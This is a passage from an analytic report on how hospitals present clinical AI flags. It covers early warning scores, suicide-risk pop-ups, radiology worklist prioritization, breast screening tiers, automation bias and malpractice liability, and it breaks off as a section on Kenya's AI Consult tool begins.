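The size of the effect supports their caution. Activations rose by about 12 per 100 high-risk stays, while deaths fell by 3 to 5 per 100, depending on whether the figure is adjusted. If the additional activations were the only cause, one in three or four of them would have prevented a death, a rate few medical treatments match. The team may also have arrived earlier for patients it would have seen anyway, which the number of activations doesn't measure.

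The number of additional calls that were false is harder to determine. The lack of a clear rise in transfers could mean that the team treated patients successfully on the ward, or that many calls were unnecessary. The hospitals could distinguish between these explanations by counting the visits in which the team changed nothing. That count would be imperfect, since a quick visit that reassures everyone has some value.

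Automatic calls can also make death rates misleading, as an earlier study shows. In *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score*, hospital mortality fell from 38.5% to 27.2% after the system was introduced. But deaths rose slightly, from 218 to 231, while the group grew from about 566 patients to about 849. If the automatic alert brought in patients who were less ill, the death rate would have fallen even if care had not improved. The New Jersey study is less vulnerable to this problem because it counted high-risk patients whether or not the team was called.

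A non-randomized study at Mount Sinai, in New York, also supports sending alerts directly to someone. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* reports that real-time alerts made patients 43% more likely to have their care escalated, and that fewer patients died. No trial has yet randomly assigned hospitals to send the same red alert to either the bedside or the response team, so the case for bypassing the bedside nurse rests on comparisons between different programmes.

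RWJBarnabas is now studying patients whose scores are rising quickly, which would address a weakness of fixed tiers. A patient whose score climbs from 32 to 58 in an hour stays yellow, while one who has been stable at 61 all day is red.

### Whether better scores help low-risk patients

Machine-learning scores are more complex to run than NEWS, which a nurse can add up from a few vital signs. A Danish study in *The Lancet Digital Health* tested whether the added complexity is worthwhile, using data from about 2.1 million stays at 15 hospitals between 2018 and 2023. It compared NEWS with a machine-learning model that also used laboratory results and medical history, measuring how well each identified patients who would die within 24 hours.

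According to Yesil's (2026) summary of the results, *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients*, the complex model correctly identified at most 1.9 more deaths per 10,000 patients than NEWS did. The gain was 0.9 per 10,000 among low-risk patients, with a NEWS of 4 or less, and 78.1 among those with a NEWS of 7 or more. The researchers also tried simplifying NEWS. Leaving out blood pressure and temperature missed only 0.1 more deaths per 10,000 in the low-risk group, but simplified scoring missed 60.2 more in the high-risk group.

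Yesil concludes that hospitals should use simple scores for most patients and reserve complex models for those who are already unstable. This is a sensible way to save effort, but the article's title goes too far. Hospitals have far more low-risk patients than high-risk ones, so a small gain per patient can add up. If nine in ten patients were at low risk, for example, they would account for about 0.8 of the 1.9 additional deaths identified per 10,000. Also, if a hospital ran the complex model only on patients with a high NEWS, the model could not flag patients whom NEWS had wrongly rated as safe.

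The Danish result doesn't necessarily contradict the CONCERN designers' view that yellow patients benefit most, because the two projects were looking for different things. Very few patients with nearly normal vital signs die within 24 hours, so even a perfect model would find few such deaths among them. CONCERN is meant to detect trouble earlier, and it uses information about nurses' behaviour that the Danish model did not have. The Danish researchers also measured only predictions, so their study can't show how many of the deaths were preventable.

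### False alarms in emergency triage

Emergency departments face the same problem when patients arrive, as a nurse has a few minutes to decide how urgently each one needs a doctor. A 2026 review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* covered 27 studies of digital tools for this task. In four studies of critical illness in adults, the AI models had a pooled AUROC of 0.874. In direct comparisons, their AUROC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher than that of conventional triage.

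Yesil (2026), in *AI Triage Catches Deterioration But Triggers False Alarms*, reports that the models could prevent 12 to 38 missed cases of critical illness per 10,000 visits, while adding 45 to 120 false alarms. Yesil considers that a lot of false alarms to accept. The increase seems more modest in a department with 200 visits a day, which would have one or two more false alarms daily and catch another critically ill patient every one to four days. If the low ends of the two ranges go together, and the high ends do too, roughly a quarter of the additional alerts would be correct, which is about the same proportion as for Epic's second sepsis model at its better sites.

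False alarms would do more harm if staff cleared a resuscitation room for every alarm, since two false ones a day could delay care for someone who needs the room. The figures are projections rather than counts from working departments, and the results varied widely between studies. A department would have to check the threshold on its own patients before using it, ideally in shadow mode.

Most flagged children, too, don't need intensive care. In *Application of an AI-Based Pediatric Early Warning Score*, 68 of 597 flagged children (11.4%) went to a paediatric intensive care unit. The other 529 alerts weren't necessarily false, because a child can need urgent treatment without needing intensive care. Of the flagged children, 412 were in the third of four triage levels, which staff would not normally treat as the most urgent. For these children, a flag could change the order in which doctors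 see patients, so a false alarm would make someone else wait longer.

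## The same flag shown as a pop-up or as a passive notice

CONCERN's coloured circles and New Jersey's text messages came from different software in different hospitals, so their results can't show whether clinicians respond better to a message than to a colour. Testing that requires a comparison in which the software flags patients the same way and only the presentation changes.

### Suicide-risk prompts in neurology clinics

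*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of this kind by researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They tested two ways of prompting clinicians in neurology clinics to ask patients about suicide. Some neurological illnesses, such as Huntington's disease, raise the risk of suicide, but these clinics did not screen every patient.

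When a patient checked in, a statistical model used the diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographic details already in the record to estimate the probability of a suicide attempt within 30 days. The team had first run the model in shadow mode. *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) reported that it performed well across 77,973 patients but needed recalibration for each new setting. The team chose a threshold of 2% for clinics without universal screening. Over six months from August 2022, 596 of 7,732 visits (8%) reached it.

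The electronic health record then randomly assigned each of these visits to one of two designs. In the passive design, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in the patient summary panel. Moving the pointer over them opened a window with options for screening the patient. In the interruptive design, the same window opened by itself. A clinician who dismissed it still had the notice in the panel, so the trial tested what a pop-up adds to a passive notice.

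| | Pop-up and notice | Notice only |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to screen | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Assessment documented in the notes | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The share of visits in which the clinician decided to screen was about 11 times as high with the pop-up as with the passive notice. Walsh and colleagues describe the difference as 18-fold, but that figure is an odds ratio. The effect was much larger than the researchers had expected when they planned the trial (20% against 5%).

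Some of the gap may come from how the study measured responses. A decision to screen counted only if the clinician recorded it in the window, which the pop-up showed to everyone. In the passive group, a neurologist who noticed the words and asked about suicide without opening the window counted as not having responded. The documentation figures may have the same flaw, because the 63 and 11 documented assessments seem to come only from visits where the clinician recorded a decision to screen.

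This could also explain why clinicians appeared to assess patients less often with the passive notice than with no prompt at all. In the same clinics a year earlier, before there were any prompts, clinicians had documented an assessment in 8% of visits by patients with similar predicted risk. A real drop would be hard to explain unless clinicians had started to take the lack of a pop-up as reassurance. That is possible, since the trial randomized visits and the same clinician could see both designs. But the count may have missed some assessments.

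The pop-up result may also overstate how often clinicians screened. In 58 of the 121 visits in which clinicians chose to screen, the notes contain no assessment. Some clinicians probably asked and didn't write it down, while others may have selected that option to close the window and then forgotten to screen. The documented rate of 22% is the safer figure, and it is still nearly three times the previous year's rate.

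### What screening found

Walsh and colleagues do not report how many patients screened positive. Clinicians left 40 comments in the alert window, and 32 were about whether the clinician had screened the patient and whether the result was negative. In four, the clinician considered the alert inappropriate for the patient.

Patients in both groups had no recorded suicide attempts, suicidal thoughts or psychiatric admissions in the 30 days after the visits. The trial therefore can't show whether the extra screening protected anyone, and it was also far too small to do so.

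The model probably gave these patients risk scores that were much too high. The average predicted risk was about 3.4%, which for 561 patients would mean about 19 attempts in 30 days, but none were recorded. Some attempts never reach a hospital's records, but Vanderbilt is unlikely to have missed all 19. If the scores were too high, the pop-ups flagged too many patients, and some clinicians were right to dismiss them. The screening may still have been useful, because a conversation about suicide can uncover distress that would never have led to an attempt within a month.

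The trial could reveal even less about alert fatigue. The 71 clinicians shared 289 pop-ups over six months, or about four each.

### Flags for bleeding in the brain

Radiologists read scans from a worklist, and software can check incoming images and flag suspected emergencies. O'Neill and colleagues tried three ways of presenting such flags at a busy academic practice between 2017 and 2019, using software that looked for bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans. Bhalla and O'Connor (2021) discuss the study in a commentary, *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?*

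The practice first showed the flags in a pop-up widget on a side monitor, and later as a mark beside the scan in the worklist. Neither display changed how long scans waited. In the third phase, the practice used the flags to reorder the list. Flagged scans then waited 12.02 minutes on average, compared with 15.45 minutes for unflagged scans.

Although the widget popped up, a radiologist could carry on reading without answering it, so it was in effect a passive alert and does not contradict the Vanderbilt result. A later study of a similar widget, *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Savage and colleagues, 2024), also found no benefit. Scans with bleeding took an average of 147.1 minutes to be reported before the department used the widget and 149.9 minutes afterwards. The study included 9,954 scans, and Radiology Business' *AI triage system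 fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* adds that the radiologists' accuracy did not change significantly either.

Reordering the list needs no attention from the radiologist, who just reads the next scan, but every scan that moves up makes other patients wait longer. The 3.4-minute gap is between flagged and unflagged scans in the same period, so part of it may be extra waiting for patients without a flag. The gain was largest for scans that doctors had ordered as routine, which would otherwise have been near the back of the list.

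### How much a longer queue matters

Moving the last of ten waiting scans to the front saves the time it takes to read the other nine. A flag saves no time when no other scan is waiting, so the same software can look useful in a department with a backlog and useless in one without.

*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation at the University of Chicago, where software moved CT scans with suspected pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) up the worklist. During working hours, when a new scan or X-ray reached the radiologists every 2.2 minutes on average, the mean time from scan to first report for patients with a clot fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes after the software was introduced. On nights, weekends and holidays, when new images came every 3.2 minutes, it fell only from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a difference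 that could easily be due to chance. Using a simulation of the queue, the researchers had predicted savings of about 30 minutes in working hours and 2 minutes outside them, fairly close to the observed savings of 22 and 3 minutes.

The agreement is encouraging, but this was a before-and-after study, and the later period included the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers also had to exclude about a third of the scans because staff had entered completion times later than the report times.

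Thompson and colleagues list earlier studies of such software, with very mixed results. Several found savings of 7 to 12 minutes, not all statistically significant. One study, of clots found by chance on scans done for other reasons, found that the median time to a report fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148 minutes. Those scans were not urgent and waited much longer to be read, so the software could save more time.

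### Faster reports without faster care

A patient benefits from a faster report only if someone acts on it sooner. The largest test of this is the LungIMPACT trial, which Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. It covered 93,326 primary care chest X-rays at five English hospital trusts.

Like the Vanderbilt trial, LungIMPACT varied only how staff received the AI's findings. The software marked possible abnormalities on every X-ray, and the radiologists and radiographers who wrote the reports could always see the marks. On randomly chosen days, the software also sent a notification to the worklist so that staff could read the suspicious X-rays first.

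| Median time from X-ray to | With prioritization | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| CT scan (any reason) | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan (if within 14 days) | 8 days | 8 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the time to the report changed significantly. It fell by 13 hours, a respectable reduction for a radiology department, but patients in England were waiting about 15 days for a chest CT, and the flag did not shorten that wait. Staff did only 172 CT scans on the same day as the X-ray, 88 with prioritization and 84 without.

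In a smaller earlier study by some of the same researchers, radiographers reported the X-ray immediately and could send the patient for a CT scan the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals that install such software for these X-rays should not use it to prioritize worklists. They suggest that hospitals could instead have an AI flag trigger an immediate human review and, if the reviewer agrees, further tests.

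A health board in Glasgow tried something similar. Katriona Brooksbank, who leads innovation there, told a conference that staff now phoned patients about suspicious X-rays instead of writing to their GPs, and that some patients had their CT scan the same day, according to Futurescot. Her account isn't a trial result, and the board hasn't yet adopted the software at scale. The University of Glasgow's *The RADICAL Study* lists four papers on the project's 87,000 X-rays as still being written.

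LungIMPACT also shows how many flags the reporters had to discount. Experts reviewed X-rays on which the software and the report disagreed. Of the software's marks for "opacity", a cloudy area in the lung, they judged 7,931 right and 11,284 wrong. Reporters said they dismissed most false marks quickly. But 53 of the 558 people who turned out to have lung cancer had an X-ray that the software marked as abnormal and the reporter called normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 when both the software and the reporter had found something abnormal. Some of those marks may have deserved a second look, although Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few cases in which the reporter was definitely wrong, and the marked abnormality was not necessarily the cancer.

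A Yale study of pulmonary embolism, which is far more urgent than suspected lung cancer, also found no benefit in the care that followed the report. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026) reports that Michelle Li and colleagues compared emergency patients with serious clots before and after the software began showing pop-ups in the worklist, 484 patients in all. The time to the report was just over an hour in both periods, and neither the time to treatment nor the length of stay changed significantly. Reports took about two hours at night and half an hour during the day, but patients recovered about equally well. Li concluded that the speed of the report was probably not what limited their recovery.

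Stroke may be an exception. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, describes software that detects a blockage in one of the brain's large arteries. With the software, hospitals notified the stroke team 22 minutes sooner, and doctors began the procedure to remove the clot 23 minutes sooner. Little of the time saved by notifying the team earlier appears to have been lost before the procedure. A stroke team is ready to treat a patient as soon as it is notified, while a lung cancer patient has to wait again.

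### A tool that doctors had to open

The most passive design shows nothing until the clinician asks. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, summarizes a four-week, 1,138-patient study in *Nature Medicine* of SHAKED, a decision support tool built on several language models. Doctors in one unit of a busy emergency department could consult the tool, while a parallel unit worked without it.

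Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Each additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a doctor would open it by 28%. If a doctor opens the tool for 60% of patients at the start of a shift, and the odds fall by the same proportion every hour, the doctor will open it for about 29% of patients after four hours and 10% after eight.

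Yesil blames tiredness during shifts for the overall decline, but doctors work long shifts in the first week as well as the fourth, so tiredness can't by itself explain why use halved over a month. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which cases the tool helped with. They were more likely to use it for radiology consultations, which suggests they were choosing when to use it.

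Tiredness is a more plausible explanation for the hourly decline, though the work can also change late in a shift, as doctors finish with existing patients and prepare to hand over. The study didn't test a version that interrupted doctors, so it can't show whether a pop-up would have kept use from falling. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, so it isn't clear that more use would have helped them.

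The hourly pattern is worrying for a safety check because, if doctors make more mistakes when they are tired, they use an optional tool least when they most need it. An interruptive alert doesn't depend on the doctor remembering to look, but it arrives when the doctor has the least attention to spare. Henreid and colleagues (2026) found that emergency doctors already spent more than a third of their shifts at the computer, which was more time than they spent with patients, and frequently switched between activities.

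### What a pop-up costs

The Vanderbilt figures allow a rough estimate of how many interruptions it takes to get one more response. Clinicians decided to screen in 121 of the 289 visits with a pop-up. If they had seen only the passive notice, they would have decided to screen in about 11. That works out to 2.6 interruptions for each extra decision to screen, and about 5.5 for each extra documented assessment. Even if every interruption wasted a full minute, each extra documented assessment would require under six minutes of interruptions, plus the time for the assessment itself. That time is easy to justify if one assessment in 50 finds a patient in danger but much harder if almost none do, and the trial does not show how often they do.

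The estimate also leaves out the effect on other alerts. A pop-up about suicide risk takes some of the attention clinicians would have given to a pop-up about a drug interaction, but a trial of one tool measures only the responses to that tool. The tool's developers get all the benefit of interrupting clinicians and are little affected when other alerts get less attention.

That burden was small at Vanderbilt because the pop-ups were rare. Suppose the hospital added 19 more tools, each interrupting 8% of visits. No single tool would seem excessive, but the average visit would have 1.6 pop-ups, and about four visits in five would have at least one if the tools flagged patients independently. If each additional pop-up lowered the response by 30%, as each additional reminder did in the New York study, the share of suicide-risk pop-ups that led to a decision to screen would fall from 42% to about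 24%. This is only an illustration, since clinicians may treat a suicide warning differently from a vaccine reminder.

Clinicians might respond even less over time. The Vanderbilt team had introduced the prompts at seminars, by email and with a video, and checked in with the clinics every month, which few hospitals would keep up for years. A neurologist who has seen four pop-ups has barely begun to learn how often the warning is right, and after 40 negative screens may well dismiss the next pop-up unread. Such a decline is not inevitable, but one began in Seoul after about a year, and a six-month trial there would have missed it.

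Brigham's version of Epic, which interrupted clinicians for every severity tier, shows that pop-ups may achieve little once they are routine. CONCERN's passive colours were associated with fewer deaths, so a passive alert can still be useful. Clinicians on a ward check the patient list many times a day, so they have several chances to notice a yellow circle. A neurologist may see the patient for one short visit and never look at the summary panel.

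A longer trial could measure these downsides by randomizing clinicians rather than visits, running for well over a year, and counting both positive screens and clinicians' responses to their other alerts. Hospitals might also avoid the interruption. Vanderbilt's model produces its result by the time the patient checks in, so the front desk could give flagged patients a short questionnaire in the waiting room. The neurologist would then see a pop-up only if the patient's answers were worrying. Walsh and colleagues did not test this, and some patients may be less open on a form than with a doctor.

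## Breast screening: how readers treat low-risk and high-risk categories

Hospitals use AI in breast screening to pick out a few patients for extra attention, as the suicide-risk prompts at Vanderbilt were meant to do, but also to reduce the work spent on most patients. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, although very few of the women have cancer and breast radiologists are scarce. Giving less attention to low-scoring mammograms could save a lot of work. The danger is under-flagging, where a mammogram that shows cancer gets a low score and may then get only a quick look from one person.

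### From score to number of readers

The best evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomized trial of nearly 106,000 women in southwest Sweden. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that software called Transpara looked for suspicious areas and scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Its developers had calibrated it to give each score to about a tenth of mammograms. A 10 therefore means that a mammogram is among the most suspicious, but it doesn't mean that the woman probably has cancer.

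Scores of 1 to 7 counted as low risk, 8 and 9 as intermediate, and 10 as high. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a 10. The software also marked roughly the top 1% as "10H", or extra high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall women with this mark for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

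The radiologists could see the score in their worklist before they opened the images. When a score was low, the first reader therefore knew that cancer was unlikely, and there was no second reader. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) call the influence of seeing the score a "beneficial bias", intended to reduce false alarms among low scores and missed cancers among high ones.

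But expecting to find nothing may lead radiologists to miss more cancers as well as raise fewer false alarms. Wolfe, a Harvard professor who commented on similar software in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), points out that readers miss more cases of a disease when it is rarer among the images they read.

### What the trial found

Hernström and colleagues reported the screening results, and Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, added two years of follow-up.

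| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms.

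Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, after a mammogram that seemed normal. They are an important check on a low-risk category, because a cancer that a radiologist overlooks may cause symptoms before the next round. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference between 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers set out to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did. AI support therefore seems safe by this measure, but the trial did not show that it prevents interval cancers.

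The rise in the share of cancers found at screening also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light before the next round. Finding them early may help those women, although some of the cancers might never have caused harm. Of the 76, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless.

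The benefit may also depend on how a country organizes its screening. AuntMinnie reports that a study led by Emily Ambinder at Johns Hopkins, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, used AI in a different way and found no significant change in cancer detection or recalls.

### Cancers with a low score

Lång and colleagues give results for each score among the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group.

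| Score | Readers | Women | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 (low) | One | 30,464 | 259 | 6 |
| 8–9 (intermediate) | One | 6,351 | 181 | 30 |
| 10 (high) | Two | 2,875 | 416 | 208 |

The low tier included about three-quarters of the women but only 6 of the 244 cancers. A radiologist would have to read about 5,000 low-risk mammograms to find one cancer, but only 14 high-risk ones. Recalls from the low tier were nearly always false alarms, with 43 women recalled for each cancer found.

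These figures strongly support spending less time on low scores, but they count only the cancers that radiologists found. A cancer that a radiologist overlooked on a mammogram with a score of 3 would not be among the six. It might appear later as an interval cancer, but the published results do not break down interval cancers by score.

A Norwegian study suggests that many of the interval cancers in MASAI's AI group would have had scores below 10. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* tested software with the same ten-point scale on earlier mammograms from 305 women with interval cancers, and only 40% had a score of 10. If the same were true in MASAI, a single radiologist would have read the mammograms for about 49 of the AI group's 82 interval cancers. A second reader would not necessarily have caught them, because two radiologists had read all the Norwegian mammograms, and some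 cancers are invisible at screening or grow quickly afterwards.

Lång told AuntMinnie, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, that her team is reviewing which interval cancers were visible in retrospect and running the software on mammograms from the comparison group. The team can then compare how radiologists read low-risk mammograms with and without seeing the score, which would test for false reassurance much more directly.

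### What a "normal" tag did in Germany

A study of 461,818 women in Germany allows a rough version of this comparison. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes software that tagged 57% of mammograms as "normal". Two radiologists still read every mammogram, but could choose each time whether to use the viewer with AI.

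Readers who used it spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag. Part of this difference is expected because a plainly normal mammogram is quicker to read with or without a tag.

The software also classified the mammograms that radiologists read without AI, but didn't show the radiologists the results. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms tagged normal. In the other group, they found 25 among 107,164 that would have had the same tag. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36, so the tag may have led them to overlook about 16.

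This is only weak evidence of harm. The numbers are small, and the two groups may have differed because radiologists chose when to use AI. Radiologists also recalled slightly more of the normal mammograms in the AI group (1.2%, against 1.1%), which simple inattention would not explain.

The same software had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5% of mammograms. If a radiologist judged one of these normal, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077, or 48%. Those changes led to 204 cancer diagnoses. After adjustment, radiologists using AI detected about one more cancer per 1,000 women, so any loss from the normal tags was much smaller than the gain. But a hospital could keep the safety net and hide the tags. It would lose some of the time saved, but its radiologists would read each mammogram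 without knowing whether the software had classified it as normal.

The safety of a low tier also depends on where designers set the threshold. In the German AI group, radiologists found one cancer for every 7,700 mammograms with a normal tag. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* examined a use of AI in which nobody would read the low-risk mammograms. The software would have ruled out 85,220 mammograms, including 141 with cancers that radiologists had caught, or about one in 600. It would also have kept for reading 66 cancers that radiologists had missed, and finding some of those would offset part of the loss.

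### Deliberately wrong categories

Screening trials can't easily show whether a radiologist would have judged a mammogram differently without the AI's assessment. Experimenters can test this by giving radiologists wrong suggestions on purpose.

In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues published *Automation Bias in Mammography*, an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The categories came from BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting mammograms. Categories 1 and 2 mean nothing to worry about, 3 means a finding is probably benign but needs a follow-up scan, and 4 and 5 usually lead to a biopsy. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

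The review *Augmentation or erosion* summarizes how often radiologists chose the correct category.

| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestions were correct. When they were wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still chose the wrong category for more than half of the mammograms. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the study did not include readings without AI. It therefore can't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have got wrong anyway.

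A graded category can influence a reader in either direction because neighbouring categories are often both defensible. Suppose a radiologist is hesitating between categories 3 and 4. A suggested 2 makes 3 seem cautious enough, and the patient waits months for another scan. A suggested 5 makes 4 seem like the minimum, and the patient has a biopsy. The radiologist hasn't accepted the suggestion outright in either case. The inexperienced radiologists in the experiment were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high.

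The share of correct categories is an imperfect measure of harm. It counts confusing 1 with 2, which makes little difference to the woman, the same as confusing 2 with 4, which could delay a cancer diagnosis. It can also miss harm when the category is right. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, some chose the right category but changed their recommendation for the patient to fit a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19.4% of the cases where the AI estimate was wrong and the resident's category was right.

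Smaller AI errors can also mislead radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan, who shifted 30% of an AI system's suggestions by one category. When six radiologists saw the suggestion first, they followed the wrong category in 36.1% of these cases. When they read the mammogram first, they abandoned a correct judgement for the wrong suggestion in 33.9%. Reading first seems to have given little protection here, although it is commonly recommended for preventing automation bias.

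Adding heatmaps of the areas behind each suggestion roughly halved both rates. But radiologists saw the heatmaps in the last of three rounds with the same mammograms, so familiarity may have helped. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, and the AI was wrong far more often than a working system should be, so the study can show that radiologists are open to this influence, but not how often it would mislead them in ordinary screening.

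### False reassurance and false alarms

A wrong AI suggestion can make a reader miss a cancer or recall a healthy woman. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) examined these errors separately in *Automation bias in action*. Ten experienced readers from England's national screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later, while cameras tracked their eyes. The software marked any area it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers had chosen many mammograms that the software got wrong, including 14 cancers it failed to mark and 14 normal mammograms it marked.

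The readers' median sensitivity for the cancers that the software missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. For a typical reader, that means missing four or five more of the 14 cancers. The readers did better with AI on the false alarms, clearing 39% of the normal mammograms, up from 21% without it.

The second result is surprising, since a false mark should make a reader more suspicious. The scores beside the marks may explain it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one example, a normal mammogram on which the marks had scores of only 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something on that mammogram without AI, but only two did so with it. Readers who were already worried about an area may have found a low score reassuring. If so, the low score mattered more than the mark, and a score of 90% might have had the opposite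 effect.

The eye-tracking data give some support to the idea that readers search less when the software finds nothing. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. This difference is small compared with the large drop in sensitivity, so readers may have looked at many of the cancers and dismissed them.

Taib and colleagues conclude that developers should set thresholds to avoid false reassurance. That is reasonable if readers can easily dismiss false marks, but they can't always. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader corrected the AI's false alarms for 63% of benign large calcifications but only 21% of benign masses. In the English study, median reading time also rose with the number of marks, from 25 seconds with none to 34 seconds with four or more.

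Another option is to hide the AI's output when the AI is uncertain, but clinicians may take the lack of a result as reassurance. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this outside breast screening. On cases where the AI was wrong, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 63% without AI and 53% with it. Withholding uncertain predictions brought accuracy back to 62%, but clinicians missed more diagnoses.

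### Blame for ignoring a flag

Over the whole trial, the Swedish radiologists recalled only 38.9% of women with a mammogram in the top tier (10H), despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Many of their dismissals were probably right. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, high-scored mammograms without cancer mostly showed calcifications that radiologists rated as low suspicion.

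Radiologists who fear a lawsuit may find it harder to dismiss a flag. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants were more likely to hold the radiologist responsible for the same mistake if an AI system had detected the abnormality. For the brain bleed, 72.9% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged it, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%.

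Telling the jurors how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient. Among those told that half of the AI's positive results were false alarms, 48.8% sided with the patient over the flagged brain bleed, down from 72.9%. This was about the same as when the AI had missed the bleed, so jurors no longer placed extra blame on the radiologist for missing a bleed the AI had flagged. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports a similar effect when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed. About a third of jurors sided with the patient, rather than half, after learning how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

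The participants read short descriptions rather than serving on juries in real trials, and the experiment did not test whether radiologists change their behaviour, though they may have reason to. A healthy woman recalled because of a red flag has an unnecessary test and some anxious days, but if the radiologist dismisses the flag and the woman has cancer, her lawyer can show the jury that the software had flagged it. A radiologist who thinks a flag is probably wrong may therefore recall the woman anyway, mainly for self-protection.

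Recalls would rise sharply if many radiologists did this. Among the first 40,000 women in MASAI's AI group, radiologists recalled 416 of the 2,875 with a score of 10. If they had recalled all 2,875, total recalls would have risen from 861 to 3,320, nearly four times as many. A jury told only that the software had put a woman in its highest risk category might not realize that radiologists found cancer in just 7% of that group.

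The legal incentive to agree with the AI also applies to low tiers, because a radiologist who clears a low-risk mammogram can later point out that the AI had found nothing either.

Changing when radiologists read the scan might reduce the blame they face. In a follow-up experiment described in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, nearly 300 mock jurors were less likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result, rather than only afterwards. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer and that each practice has to weigh the extra time against the legal risk. MASAI used a compromise in which radiologists read the images before turning on the AI's marks but could see the risk score from the start.

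## AI Consult in Kenya: how a language model assigns green, yellow and red

AI Consult, the tool in the Kenyan clinics, uses a language model that reads what the clinician has typed and picks a colour by following written instructions. It can therefore comment on almost any part of a visit, from a missing temperature to an unnecessary antibiotic. Unlike the breast screening software, it doesn't calculate a score, so nobody can set its tiers by changing a threshold.

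### Penda Health and the first version

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi and sees more than 1,000 patients a day. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who study for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. They treat patients of all ages with all kinds of complaints, often without a senior doctor to consult.

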